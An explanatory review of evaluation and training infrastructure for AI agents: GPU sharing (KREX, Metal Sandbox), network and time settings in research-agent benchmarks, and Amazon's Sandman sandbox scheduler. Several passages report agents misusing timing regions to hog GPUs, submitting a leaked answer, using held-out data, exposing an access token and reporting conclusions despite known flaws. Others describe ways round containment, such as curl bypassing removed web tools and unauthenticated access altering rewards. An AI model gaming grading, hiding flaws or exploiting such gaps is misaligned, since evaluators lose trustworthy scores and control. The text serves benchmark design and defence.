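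KREX creates a pool of contexts on NVIDIA GPUs at start-up and reuses them to avoid the queue for new ones. Each agent's program runs in its own process and forwards its GPU calls to a long-lived process that holds a context. After each command, KREX releases its GPU memory and checks that the context still works. Reusing contexts could leak data between commands, so an evaluator who has to keep agents' work separate should test whether a new command can read anything the previous one left in GPU memory.

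### Throughput and accuracy

Feng and colleagues tested KREX by replaying more than 20,000 commands recorded from three agents, on 16 NVIDIA H20 and 16 AMD MI308X GPUs. With region reservation, a machine with eight H20s completed 54.8 commands per minute, 3.4 times the rate of 16.0 when each command had a GPU to itself. On the AMD GPUs, the rate rose by a factor of 2.6, from 19.4 to 50.4.

These figures measure how many commands the same GPUs can serve under a constant backlog. The replay left out the time agents spend reasoning, so an individual agent wouldn't finish its session 3.4 times sooner.

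The abstract gives timing errors as 95th-percentile inflation, meaning that 95% of measurements exceeded the exclusive-GPU time by no more than this amount:

| Length of the routine | 95th-percentile inflation |
|---|---|
| Over 10 milliseconds | 0.30% |
| Over 1 millisecond | 1.58% |
| Over 0.1 milliseconds | 3.90% |

For routines over 1 millisecond, however, the detailed results give 2.5% on the H20 and 2.4% on the AMD GPU, both above the 1.58% in the abstract. Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference, so an evaluator would be safer planning for 2.5%. Even that is close to ordinary variation, since repeating the measurements on exclusive GPUs gave 0.9% on the H20 and 3.2% on the AMD GPU. Rankings also stayed similar, with a median Kendall's coefficient of 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.82 from the repeat on exclusive GPUs.

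The comparison with unprotected sharing needs more care. The main result sets KREX's 2.5% on the H20 against 154% without protection, but KREX had MPS turned on and the unprotected set-up did not. A further experiment on the H20 turned each part on or off, with 16 commands per GPU:

| Protection | MPS | Commands per minute | 95th-percentile inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 41.9 | 154% |
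| None | On | 60.7 | 23.9% |
| GPU work only | On | 50.5 | 4.6% |
| GPU work and host processes (KREX) | Off | 44.2 | 2.2% |
| GPU work and host processes (KREX) | On | 54.8 | 2.5% |

With MPS on in both cases, KREX cut the inflation from 23.9% to 2.5% and reduced throughput by about 10%. This is still a large improvement in accuracy, but much of the difference between 154% and 2.5% comes from MPS. Freezing the host processes nearly halved the remaining error, so reserving the GPU alone would have left more error.

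Turning on MPS also brings back the risk that a fault in one process will affect others. Feng and colleagues state that a failed candidate affects only its own run, because KREX can replace the process that holds its context. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement that a fatal fault under MPS reaches every process on the GPU. Agents often write faulty GPU code, so an evaluator should submit a deliberately broken routine alongside healthy ones before relying on this configuration.

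The right number of commands per GPU depends on the hardware. The H20 worked well with 16. On the AMD GPU, even with full protection on, the average inflation was 2.15% with four commands, 7.61% with eight and 77.65% with 16. Feng and colleagues give no theoretical limit on the error, so a setting that is safe on one GPU model may not be safe on another.

### If an agent marks the wrong region

KREX enforces the marked region but doesn't check that it is correct. If the region is too broad, the timing stays accurate, but other agents wait while the GPU does work that didn't need exclusive access. If it is too narrow, part of the measurement runs alongside other agents' work and the reported time may be wrong.

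The correct boundary of a timing region isn't always obvious. Timing code usually runs the routine a few times as a warm-up before starting the clock. If an agent marks only the code between the two clock readings, it leaves out the warm-up, which is part of the measurement because it prepares the cache. A tool that marks every loop to include the warm-up may also include the correctness checks. Some libraries run timings internally, leaving no visible loop to mark. For these reasons, Feng and colleagues decided against detecting regions automatically.

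They argue that an agent that set the boundary itself can correct it when a result looks wrong, just as it fixes a bug in its own code. This seems optimistic, because an agent that gets a slow timing can't directly tell whether the boundary or the routine is at fault, and its natural response is to discard the routine. A boundary that is slightly too narrow might also distort results only when other agents on the GPU are busy, which would make the error hard to reproduce.

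An agent could also misuse the marks by wrapping a whole training job in a region, which gives it the GPU to itself for as long as the job runs. KREX does not guarantee fair access to regions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some commands could starve others. The design relies on programs to cooperate, and its time limits reduce abuse but do not prevent it.

KREX also supports a safer arrangement, in which the benchmark's developer marks the region in a fixed timing script and the agent submits only the routine. This suits final grading because the agent can't move the boundary or change how the script measures time. Evaluators who let agents write their own timing scripts could still re-time each final submission with a fixed script on an idle GPU. That would correct the final score but wouldn't recover a good version that the agent had already discarded.

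Region reservation saves the most GPU time when short measurements are separated by long stretches of other work. A job that trains a model for an hour needs the GPU for nearly the whole hour, and it would complete less training before its time limit if another job shared the GPU. Reserving the GPU only for the final timing would leave the training unprotected, and reserving it for the training would save little over reserving it for the whole command.

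### One timing slot per Mac

Wang and colleagues took a simpler approach with Metal Sandbox, which is for agents that write GPU code for Apple computers. Metal is Apple's programming interface for its GPUs. Standard Docker containers on a Mac run inside a Linux virtual machine without native access to the GPU, so Metal Sandbox runs each agent's commands directly on macOS. It uses Apple's App Sandbox, a macOS feature that limits which files a program can access. Each agent can write to its own workspace and home directory, but not to the host user's home directory or another agent's workspace.

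Each Mac has one *serial slot* and a queue. Commands that run or time GPU code are supposed to go through the slot one at a time, in order of arrival. Commands on an allowlist, which covers file operations, compilers and build tools by default, can run in parallel without waiting. All other commands go into the queue.

Metal Sandbox reserves the GPU slot for a whole command, whereas KREX reserves the GPU only for a region within a command. With Metal Sandbox, the agent doesn't have to mark anything and the system doesn't have to intercept GPU calls, but commands wait longer. In sixteen test sessions, 1,165 of 1,279 tool commands (91%) went through the serial queue. With four sessions on each of four Macs, agents spent an average of 21.0 out of 45.1 minutes waiting for their commands to start.

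The system classifies a command by its name and arguments and does not detect GPU calls. For example, the default allowlist includes the build tool Make with any arguments. If an agent writes a build file whose test step runs GPU code, "make test" will run in parallel and may disturb another agent's timing. The administrator can move Make to the serial queue, but then ordinary builds must wait too. A longer allowlist shortens the queue but makes undetected GPU use more likely.

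To spread the load, Metal Sandbox can also move a waiting command to another Mac. The controller looks for a Mac with a free slot and no queue, reserves the slot, and checks that the agent's files are available there through shared storage. It then claims the command from the original queue, which prevents it from starting in both places, and runs it on the second Mac. The output returns to the agent, which stays where it was. Only waiting commands can move, because the system can't transfer a running process or the contents of GPU memory.

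### Keeping queue time out of the agent's budget

Metal Sandbox records the time a command spends in the queue and excludes it from the agent's time budget. Each command's time limit also starts only when the command gets permission to run. In the sixteen sessions, each agent had an hour of active time and each command had ten minutes.

Without this rule, an agent's chances of success would depend on the other agents on its Mac. The four agents on the busiest Mac waited 32.7 minutes on average, and those on the least busy waited 13.3 minutes. If waiting had counted toward the one-hour limit, the first group would have lost more than half of its time and the second less than a quarter, although all sixteen agents had the same task and model. Three sessions on the busiest Mac each lasted more than 65 minutes including waiting, so a plain one-hour limit would probably have cut them off.

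The same reasoning applies to KREX, which freezes other agents' processes on a GPU when one agent enters a region. An ordinary clock keeps running during the freeze, so a harness that enforces time limits should subtract both the frozen time and any wait for the region lock from each agent's elapsed time. Otherwise, protecting one agent's measurement uses up the others' working time.

Even if the harness excludes queue time from the agent's budget, a script that checks the system clock will still count it. An agent that plans its work by that clock may then stop earlier than it needs to. The harness can avoid this by reporting the remaining budget to the agent.

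### Measured and replayed gains

Wang and colleagues used fixed test programs on four Mac minis to measure the benefit of moving commands between machines. When they submitted twelve commands of about two seconds each to one Mac, the batch took 25.3 seconds without migration and 15.1 seconds with it, a 1.68-fold speedup. With six commands of about six seconds each, migration cut the time from 36.8 to 18.0 seconds, a 2.05-fold speedup. Each result is the median of three batches.

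Both gains fall short of the fourfold speed-up possible with four machines. In the two-second test, the controller moved commands too slowly to keep the other Macs busy, and six or seven of the twelve commands still ran on the first Mac. Moving even a very short command took about 1.9 seconds, so migration suits longer commands better. When the commands were spread evenly from the start, none moved and migration made no difference.

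The other results are calculations from the sixteen agent sessions, which ran without migration. Wang and colleagues subtracted the recorded waiting time from each session and estimated that an agent with a Mac to itself would take 24.12 minutes on average. Four agents sharing a Mac averaged 45.12 minutes, so sharing should complete 4 × 24.12 / 45.12 = 2.14 times as many sessions in the same time. This assumes that the agents didn't slow each other's reasoning or commands in any other way. If they did, a session alone would take less than 24.12 minutes and the true gain would be smaller.

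To estimate the effect of migration, they replayed the recorded sessions on a simulated schedule that could move commands between Macs. The average wait fell from 21.0 to 17.1 minutes (18.8%), and the time to finish the whole batch fell from 67.6 to 52.5 minutes (22.3%). Half of the agents waited less and half waited more, because work moved from busy Macs to quieter ones. With other assumptions about delays and scheduling, the reduction in waiting ranged from about 7% to 20%.

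Replay is a fair way to compare schedules because agents would act differently in two live runs. But it can't show how an agent would respond to faster feedback, and no agent in the study worked with migration turned on.

Wang and colleagues report no test of whether timings taken in the serial slot match those on an idle Mac. The queue prevents other serial commands from running during a measurement, but compilers can still run, and Apple's processor and GPU share one pool of memory. In the KREX experiments, activity on the host alone could distort GPU timings, so some error seems likely here too. Other applications on the Mac can also use the GPU. The test task's instructions tell agents to treat timings made without exclusive access as exploratory, and reserve the formal measurements for the evaluators.

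Metal Sandbox provides even less protection against an agent that is trying to get out. Wang and colleagues state that it does not contain hostile tenants and that its file restrictions do not cover some ways of launching an application. Its commands run on the host's operating system, without the separate kernel a microVM would provide. An evaluator who suspects an agent might attack other agents on the same machine needs stronger isolation. On a Mac, that may mean using a virtual machine with a virtual GPU instead of the physical GPU the agent is supposed to program.

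## GPU, network and time settings in benchmarks of research agents

A research agent may train models for hours, read papers online and try several ideas in one run. Its result can depend on what else is running on the GPU, what the container can reach over the network and how long the run is allowed to last.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the GPU, network and time settings for AutoResearchEval, a benchmark of 100 tasks built from published scientific papers. Seventy tasks are open-ended questions, and the other 30 are optimization tasks with a measurable target, such as the best published result. Each of eight model-harness pairings attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total.

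### AutoResearchEval's shared server

All 800 runs used one server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, 256 processor cores and 3 TB of memory. Each run had its own Docker container, with read-only task files and a workspace for the agent. The containers keep the agents' files and processes separate but share the host's kernel, disk and network link.

The SLURM scheduler allocated the GPUs, and the container software made only the allocated GPU visible inside each container. An agent therefore couldn't start a job on another run's GPU by mistake or gain an advantage by spreading its work over all eight.

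A container with access to only one GPU may still have to share it. Fifteen of the tasks used a GPU, and Fei and colleagues allowed two runs on each device at a time. They don't name the sharing mechanism in their appendix. With ordinary time-slicing, either run could have slowed the other or taken GPU memory it needed, though two training jobs will usually fit in the roughly 288 GB of a B300.

Whether a run shared its GPU presumably depended on what else was in the queue, so one model may have had a GPU to itself on a task where another had to share. Because each pairing attempted each task only once, the effect of sharing can't be estimated from the scores.

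The server could also run short of processor cores. Up to 12 CPU-only tasks ran at once, and each container could use up to 32 cores and 150 GB of memory. Twelve containers at full load would need 384 cores, 50% more than the server has. Their combined memory limits are 1.8 TB, which fits in the server's memory. But the appendix doesn't specify whether GPU runs count toward the 12. If they don't, another 16 containers could be running when all eight GPUs are in use, which would raise the combined memory limits to 4.2 TB.

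Each run had four hours, after which a monitoring program stopped the container. The agent had a separate hour to set up the environment, so slow installations did not use up its working time. The appendix describes no similar allowance for time lost when other jobs on the same hardware slow a run down.

The four-hour budget may not have applied to every run. In one open-ended task, an agent built a simulation that took eight or nine minutes to run, then kept rewriting it and delivered nothing. Fei and colleagues write that the agent used its whole budget, yet the run ended after about 1,600 seconds (27 minutes). In a run that short, competition for processor cores could determine whether an agent can run its simulation two or three times.

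These gaps only slightly weaken the study's main claims. Fei and colleagues set out to catalogue how research agents fail. A slow GPU is unlikely to cause the most common failures they found, such as an agent finding a serious flaw and reporting the conclusion anyway. GPU sharing is a bigger concern for anyone who uses the optimization scores to compare models.

### Removing a search tool or blocking traffic

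On the open-ended tasks, agents could search the web and fetch pages, and their instructions said that they could install Python packages over the network. For the optimization tasks, Fei and colleagues state that they disabled internet access in all containers. The settings they list are these:

| Harness | Documented setting | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Disallows the tools for web search and page fetching | Tools |
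| Codex | Turns web search off | Tools |
| Gemini CLI | Loads a "no-web" policy file, without giving its rules | Probably tools |

All of the agents could also run shell commands. If an agent runs curl, a standard program for fetching web pages, the harness passes it on like any other command. The container's network configuration then determines whether the request gets out. To block it, the evaluator has to disconnect the container from the network or restrict it to an allowlist. The appendix describes no such block for any of the three harnesses.

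The containers may still have had network access. They probably needed some, because the harnesses called the models through a local gateway and some tasks let agents send submissions to a scoring service. An allowlist with only those two destinations would have blocked all other connections.

Blocking the container's traffic isn't enough on its own to keep an agent offline. When Fei and colleagues ran a non-Anthropic model in Claude Code on the open-ended tasks, they had to redirect its search requests to a search service backed by Anthropic. This suggests that Claude Code normally sends searches through the same connection as its calls to the model. A container that can reach only the model provider could then still receive search results, so an evaluator should also remove the agent's search tools.

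The grading also assumed that agents were offline. Fei and colleagues used an AI judge to review each run, and one rule told it to check whether the agent had read the source paper before "replicating" its findings. For the optimization tasks, the judge's instructions marked the retrieval rules as not applicable because the container had no retrieval tools. This rule would therefore not have applied if an agent had downloaded the paper with curl. The judge had access to the full log and might have noticed the download anyway, but it was not instructed to check for one.

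Evaluators can easily check for internet access by trying to fetch an outside page from a shell in each type of container before the runs start. Readers would learn more from the published result than from a list of disabled tools.

Neither kind of block helps if the answer is already in the task files. In one optimization task, agents had to learn to solve equations from training examples. The instructions gave the exact solution to one of the equations, and an agent submitted that formula without opening the training data. The formula's error was close to zero, but Fei and colleagues classed the run as invalid. The evaluator can prevent this kind of leakage only by checking the files before the agent receives them.

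### Unpublished questions and filtered searches

The open-ended tasks in AutoResearchEval come from published papers, so an agent with web access may find the answers online. Fei and colleagues rely on the judge to detect this afterwards. A benchmark can avoid the problem by asking questions that have no published answer.

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and confirmed that they knew of no published version. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions. Lee and colleagues gave the agents internet access because researchers need to search the literature and read technical documentation. Agents could use either curl or the search tools in their harness.

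This is a sensible policy for a first round, but the protection won't last. Lee and colleagues have published the agents' papers and records of their work, so an agent given the same study next year could look them up. Other scientists may also publish an answer in the meantime. A benchmark like this needs new questions from time to time, or a filter that covers its own published results.

Even when no answer is online, held-out data can also leak from local files. The automated judge flagged 23 of the 135 submissions for using held-out data during development. An evaluator could prevent some of this by keeping the held-out data in a separate grading container, as *ReproBAIT* does, although that is harder when the agent has to run its own final experiments.

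To avoid leakage, the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took their questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original papers' authors graded the agents' two submissions and rejected both. Each agent had full access to a virtual machine, the open web and an email account. One of the original papers has since become public, so its question is no longer safe to reuse with web access. Kirgis and colleagues used the other paper for a later test with a second model.

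Open access of this kind provides almost no containment. In one run, the agent saved an access token in its code repository, where anyone with read access could have copied it. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the safety-relevant behaviours they found. An agent that needs real accounts should have credentials that the evaluator can cancel at any time and that have low spending limits.

For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks from conference papers published in 2025, keeping the data and baseline methods but removing each paper's proposed method. Agents could search the web, but because the answers were already online, a filter excluded material from after October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses, including official copies of the papers, mirror sites, project pages and mentions on GitHub.

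A blocklist is weaker than an allowlist because it lets through anything its author didn't think of, and a single forgotten copy of a paper is enough to defeat it. The date limit should catch most forgotten copies if the search service dates them correctly. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe this filtering as applying to web search. The agents also had access keys for services that host models and datasets, so they needed some outside connection from the container. The main text doesn't specify whether the blocklist also applied to shell commands.

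No network setting can remove what a model learned in training. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that probably appeared after the training cutoffs of widely used models, but this protection weakens as models with later cutoffs come into use.

The table compares the four set-ups. The last column lists what is missing from the main text or, for AutoResearchEval, from the hardware appendix.

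| Source | GPU | Time and money | Network | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, AutoResearchEval | B300, with up to two runs per GPU, for 15 tasks | 4 hours, plus 1 hour for set-up | Open-ended tasks: web tools and package installation. Optimization tasks: web tools removed | How runs shared a GPU, which runs had a neighbour, and whether a network-level block existed |
| Lee and colleagues, Into the Unknown | Eight H200s for six studies, none for the other nine | No time limit, up to five rounds of relaunching | Open | Whether several runs used a machine at once |
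| Garikaparthi and colleagues, ResearchGym | One A100 with 80 GB | 12 hours and $10 of model use, or 24 hours and $20 for Claude Code and Codex | Filtered web search, 160 blocked addresses | Whether runs shared the A100, and whether the filter covered shell commands |
| Kirgis and colleagues, two case studies | Rented GPUs, including jobs on three A100s | 120 hours plus a 24-hour extension, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits | Open | Size of the virtual machine and the GPU credits, and whether other customers shared the rented hardware |

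All four studies report the type of GPU, but only Fei and colleagues say how many runs could share one. Garikaparthi and colleagues compare more than 20 benchmarks in a survey table with columns for GPU memory, time and cost, but none for GPU sharing or network access. Two benchmarks could therefore have identical entries even if one gave each agent a whole GPU and the other gave each agent half of one.

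ResearchGym may have run several tasks at once on one GPU or one task at a time, and either would have been practical. Its tasks each need at most 12 GB of GPU memory, so several would fit on an 80 GB card. The 15 main runs would take only seven and a half days one after another, even if each used its full 12 hours.

### When sharing changes a score

A second job on the same GPU can reduce how much training an agent completes within its time limit. Suppose a training job runs at 2 steps per second when it has the GPU to itself. With a limit of five hours (18,000 seconds), it completes 36,000 steps. If a second job takes half of the GPU's time throughout, the rate falls to 1 step per second and the first job completes only about 18,000 steps.

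The effect on the score depends on how many steps the agent wanted and whether the clock stops it:

| Training plan | GPU to itself | Shared equally | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps, 5-hour limit | Done in 1 h 23 min | Done in 2 h 47 min | Delay |
| 24,000 steps, 5-hour limit | Done in 3 h 20 min | Stopped at 18,000 | Score may change |
| As many steps as possible, 5-hour limit | 36,000 steps | 18,000 steps | Score may change |
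| 36,000 steps, no limit | Done in 5 h | Done in 10 h | Delay |

Running fewer steps doesn't always lower the score. If the model stops improving after 15,000 steps, both versions of the third plan end with about the same accuracy. If it is still improving at 18,000 steps, it misses the rest of the gain because of sharing. A job that saves its model only at the end may get no score if it runs out of time first.

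A delay can also affect the score by limiting how many ideas an agent can test. An agent with a GPU to itself could complete the 10,000-step training three times in five hours and keep the best of three ideas, but with a shared GPU it could complete the training only once. For research agents, which are supposed to try several approaches, the number of completed runs may matter more than the length of any single run.

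Another job on the same GPU does the most harm if it starts after the agent has planned its training run. Training programs usually shrink the model's updates gradually over the planned number of steps. If the agent plans for 36,000 steps but time runs out at 18,000, the updates are still large and the model hasn't converged. It will usually be worse than a model trained on a schedule designed for 18,000 steps. An agent that shares the GPU from the start can at least measure the lower speed and plan for it.

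Agents do take such measurements. In one AutoResearchEval run, an agent first timed its training at 14.67 seconds per step, recognized that most of this was one-time preparation, and measured again at 0.10 seconds. It then tested the whole process with real data and got 0.22 seconds. At that speed, four hours would allow about 67,000 steps, and a neighbour that arrived later could have made any plan based on this figure too long. (The training failed for an unrelated reason. The agent ended its session, expecting the harness to wake it later, and the container shut down with the training still running.)

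The same measurements show why splitting GPU time equally between two jobs doesn't always halve their speed. With real data, a step took more than twice as long as the computation alone, so the GPU was probably waiting for data more than half the time. Another job could use some of that idle time, and each job would then lose less than half its speed. But data preparation uses CPU cores, which may also be scarce on a shared server.

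The loss can also exceed half. Under time-slicing, a neighbour with three busy processes would leave the first job a quarter of the GPU's time, so in the example it would complete 9,000 steps instead of 36,000.

### Which limit stops the run

*Into the Unknown* has no time limit, so a slow GPU should mostly cause delay. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours in total, or about 14 hours each on average. When Lee and colleagues compared agents on the same study, those that ran longer tended to meet fewer of the grading criteria (a correlation of about −0.3). The slowest agents were also among the weakest, so this doesn't show that extra time is harmful. Across different studies by the same agent, they found no clear relationship.

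Even without a time limit, a delay may change what an agent does. In one ResearchGym experiment, an agent started three training jobs at once and checked on them regularly. The logs stayed empty, so the agent assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. It ended with a score of zero. A job slowed only by another workload on the same hardware could also leave its logs empty, and an agent might then abandon a good idea.

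ResearchGym's 12-hour limit makes it more sensitive to GPU sharing, though perhaps not to small losses of GPU time. Performance usually stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, which generally didn't help. Losing one hour to another job on the same GPU might therefore have little effect, but losing half of the GPU's time would leave the equivalent of six hours of training. The benchmark also scores agents on how many sub-tasks they complete. In one run, an agent completed five of ten before its time ran out, and a slower GPU would probably have reduced that number.

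Time was rarely the main constraint in the two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues found that both agents running Claude Opus 4.8 left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. These agents would have lost little working time to slower GPUs, but they could have used up their GPU credits sooner, because a provider that charges by the hour charges more for a slow job.

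An evaluator can measure the effect of sharing a GPU by running a fixed training script under the benchmark's time limit, once alone and once alongside another typical job. Logging the training speed and the number of jobs on the GPU throughout each real run would also help, since a sudden drop in speed when another job starts would show which runs to repeat.

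## How Amazon's Sandman schedules sandboxes on a shared cluster

The cluster has to create an agent's sandbox before the agent can use a processor or a GPU, and runs compete for sandbox creation too. At Amazon, a service called Sandman creates sandboxes for reinforcement-learning jobs on a shared Kubernetes cluster. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sandman* that the service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training jobs between 3 and 17 October 2026.

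These jobs train models, but each one contains many graded attempts. An agent works on a software task in one sandbox. When it stops, the trainer copies its changes to a second sandbox, runs the tests there, and uses the result as a reward to update the model. An evaluation goes through the same steps but reports the result as a score, so it puts the same load on the cluster. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses one platform, DSec, for both. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states that a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

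Both papers were written by operators of the systems they describe, and the figures come from their own logs and tests. The 3.13 million sandboxes also came from earlier versions of Sandman, which lacked its current pacing, spreading and cleanup. The total shows how heavy the demand was, but the evidence for those fixes comes from much smaller tests.

### One request, from admission to deletion

A typical request is for a sandbox with two processors and 8 GB of memory. It goes through six steps:

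1. The Kubernetes API server passes the request to *admission webhooks*, small services that check or change each request before the cluster accepts it. If they don't answer, the request fails.
2. The scheduler picks a machine. Sandman reserves a sandbox's full processor and memory limits in advance, and memory usually runs out first. One common type of machine has enough processors for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21.
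3. The network plugin gives the sandbox an IP address from a small supply that it keeps ready on each machine.
4. The machine fetches the task's image unless it has a cached copy. With images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, the median creation time was 17.4 seconds with a fetch and 4.1 seconds without one.
5. A small program inside the sandbox starts listening for the agent's commands. Sandman hands the sandbox over only after this program passes a health check.
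6. When the trainer has finished with the sandbox, Sandman deletes it.

All jobs on the cluster share the services behind the first three steps, so sandbox creation can stall even when plenty of processors are free. In one campaign, about 99.5% of the failures to obtain a sandbox happened because the API server couldn't reach admission webhooks, according to Yan and colleagues.

The time limit for creating a sandbox also has to cover fetching its image. In a check of 280 tasks, a 120-second limit left nine without a grading result, so Sandman now lets each job set its own creation limit. Neither fetch time nor time in the scheduler's queue should count against the agent's own time limit.

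Sandman can start sandboxes before anyone requests them. In three paired training experiments, this cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but raised the processor-hours reserved for sandboxes to about 2.5 times the previous level. The experiments did not show that training became faster, and the option is off by default.

### Pacing requests to protect admission

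Training jobs start many attempts at once, so requests for sandboxes arrive in bursts. When two of Amazon's jobs started together, they sent 132 creation requests in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second over that campaign.

The worst documented overload of the admission webhooks happened when an evaluation sent requests as fast as it could. The webhook service, then a single copy with 384 MB of memory, couldn't keep up, and neither the evaluation nor other jobs on the cluster could create sandboxes reliably. Yan and colleagues put the loss at no more than 1,145 GPU-hours. Amazon then ran three larger copies on separate machines and began to pace requests. A later series of 38,377 sandbox creations produced no admission errors, but the load and the sandboxes were different, so this doesn't show how much the new copies or the pacing helped.

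Sandman paces requests to create sandboxes with a *token bucket*. Tokens accumulate at a fixed rate up to a maximum, and each request uses one. A short burst can use up the saved tokens, after which requests wait for new ones. If the cluster rejects a request because it is overloaded, Sandman sends the request through the same bucket again after a partly random delay.

The best evidence for pacing comes from a competing system. Yan and colleagues had 16 client programs request 10,000 sandboxes at once from agent-sandbox, an open-source manager for Kubernetes, and then added retries and pacing to the clients:

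| Client set-up for agent-sandbox | Usable sandboxes | Left behind when the clients exited |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,124 | 2,570 |
| With retries | 6,459 | 2,913 |
| With retries and pacing | 10,000 | 0 |

Each row is a single run, but the differences are very large. Retries alone helped only partly, presumably because they sent more traffic to services that were already rejecting it.

Sandman also delivered all 10,000 sandboxes, taking 308 seconds, compared with 547 seconds for the best agent-sandbox setup with 16 clients. This comparison is less convincing because Amazon's team spent more effort tuning its own system. In repeated tests without network restrictions and with a single agent-sandbox client, the two systems' completion times overlapped.

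Pacing makes requests wait. If 1,000 requests arrive together and the limit is ten per second, the last one waits 100 seconds and the median wait is 50. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a delay before a command does little harm, because to the agent it looks like a slow reply from the model. A shortage of processor time during the command is worse, because it affects what the agent measures. The same reasoning applies to a delay in creating a sandbox, as long as the wait doesn't count toward the agent's time.

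Sandman limits how fast each job creates sandboxes, but it has no limit covering all the jobs on the cluster. By default each client may create 20 sandboxes per second, so 16 clients may together create 320 per second. If the pool that shares out sandboxes within a job returns certain errors, a worker creates one directly, regardless of the pool's rate limit or maximum size. This happened for 4.3% of the gradings in one experiment.

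### Spreading sandboxes over machines

Even a well-paced burst of sandboxes can concentrate on a few machines, because Kubernetes' scheduler favours machines that already hold the requested image. This saves a download, but the sandboxes sent to those machines use up the IP addresses that the network plugin has ready there.

Yan and colleagues tested this with two batches of 1,000 sandboxes, created at ten per second on a cluster with 375 eligible machines. For the first batch, Sandman asked the scheduler to spread the sandboxes evenly. The second used default scheduling:

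| | Spread | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used | 375 | 72 |
| Most sandboxes from the batch on one machine | 3 | 65 |
| Sandboxes that failed their first address assignment | 0 | 254 |
| Time from creation to ready, 99th percentile | 8 seconds | 57 seconds |

The plugin's target was at least 16 addresses on each machine, so it is not surprising that it fell behind when up to 65 sandboxes landed on one. All 254 sandboxes eventually got an address and started. The median wait, including time in the pacing queue, was only slightly shorter with spreading, at 56.2 seconds compared with 61.8 without.

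This comparison covers only one pair of batches, and the default batch ran three minutes after the other, so conditions on the cluster may have changed in between. The team had planned twelve batches but stopped after two, under a rule meant to protect other users' workloads. A gap of 254 to 0 is hard to explain by chance, but the size of the benefit on another cluster, or on the same cluster an hour later, is unknown.

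Spreading sandboxes across machines requires more image fetches. In the spread batch, 263 machines had to fetch the image, while in the default batch every machine used already had it. For tasks with images of several gigabytes, a fetch added about 13 seconds to the median creation time. Spreading could therefore slow the typical sandbox even if it speeds up the slowest ones. The scheduler treats the request to spread as a preference, so it may still put many sandboxes on one machine when the others are full.

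Spreading also can't help when the whole network runs short of addresses. Amazon once scaled up to 11,858 sandboxes at once, each with a tenth of a processor and 128 MB of memory. The sandboxes took addresses from networks that GPU machines also used, so the team stopped at 12,000 requests to leave some free. Sandboxes this small barely load the processors, so an evaluator who plans capacity only by processors and memory could miss the address limit.

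DSec spreads its load differently. Its placement service picks a few suitable machines at random and chooses the least loaded of them. If it always chose the least loaded machine in the whole cluster, it might send thousands of simultaneous requests to the same one before that machine's load figure changed. The service also counts its own recent placements that don't yet appear in the load reports, and each machine can still refuse a sandbox when it is short of capacity.

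### Sandboxes that outlive their requests

If a worker's request for a sandbox times out after the API server has accepted it, the sandbox still starts, but no worker is waiting for it and nothing deletes it. The worker tries again and gets a second sandbox. The abandoned one keeps its reserved memory, which makes the next request more likely to time out too.

In a stress test of an earlier version, Sandman created 13,516 sandboxes for agents and deleted 7,612. The other 5,904 remained until Kubernetes removed them when the job shut down. Agents may have been using up to 1,723 of these, so at least 4,181 were surplus. At the usual sandbox size, the surplus would fill about 200 machines that hold 21 sandboxes each.

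Sandman now keeps handling a request after the caller has gone. It waits for the sandbox to appear, then deletes it or keeps it for a later request. It retries each deletion until the API server confirms it. As a last resort, Kubernetes deletes a job's remaining sandboxes when the trainer's pod is deleted.

The API server sometimes reports a failure after it has stored the new sandbox. After such an error, Sandman looks the sandbox up by name and deletes it only if it carries the identifier of the original request. On a shared cluster, this check prevents Sandman from deleting another owner's sandbox with the same name. In a simulated name conflict, a simpler version that deleted the named sandbox after any error removed another owner's sandbox in all 40 trials.

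These rules have drawbacks. A worker that cancels must wait for the creation to finish, and a late sandbox kept for reuse occupies capacity that another job might need. If Sandman's process ends, its record of unfinished deletions is lost. Sandman also doesn't periodically search the cluster for sandboxes without an owner, so an unanticipated leak could last as long as the training job.

Yan and colleagues then sent 300 requests to each of several systems and cancelled many of them at random moments. Sandman and agent-sandbox left nothing behind. OpenSandbox, another open-source system, left 191 sandboxes after 215 cancellations, but the test set its sandboxes to expire after four hours instead of the default ten minutes. With the default, most of those left behind would have expired fairly quickly.

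DSec uses a simpler safeguard, a maximum sandbox lifetime. This safeguard is weak for machine-learning agents because the limit has to be longer than the longest legitimate run. If some runs train models for twelve hours, an abandoned sandbox may also hold its memory for twelve hours.

Deleting a sandbox also protects later runs from anything an earlier run left in it. Sandman can reuse grading sandboxes to create fewer of them, and Yan and colleagues tested the risk of reuse by planting leftovers in them. When they reset only the code repository between gradings, 64 of 787 results were wrong. None were wrong when Sandman compared files, installed packages and running processes with a record made at the start, and restored or replaced the sandbox if they differed. The comparison covers only what is in the record, so a fresh sandbox is still safer, and Sandman uses one by default.

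### Two access-control failures

Sandman's outbound guard blocks connections that a sandbox opens, but it must allow replies to connections from outside because the agent's commands arrive over the cluster's network. In earlier versions, the program that received these commands required no credentials. When the team tested this on the live cluster, an unrelated pod was able to run commands in sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked.

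Such a pod could have changed the files in a grading sandbox, and therefore the reward. It could presumably also have carried data out, since the guard allows replies. Yan and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had done this, but they didn't audit for it, and Sandman keeps no log of past requests from which they could tell.
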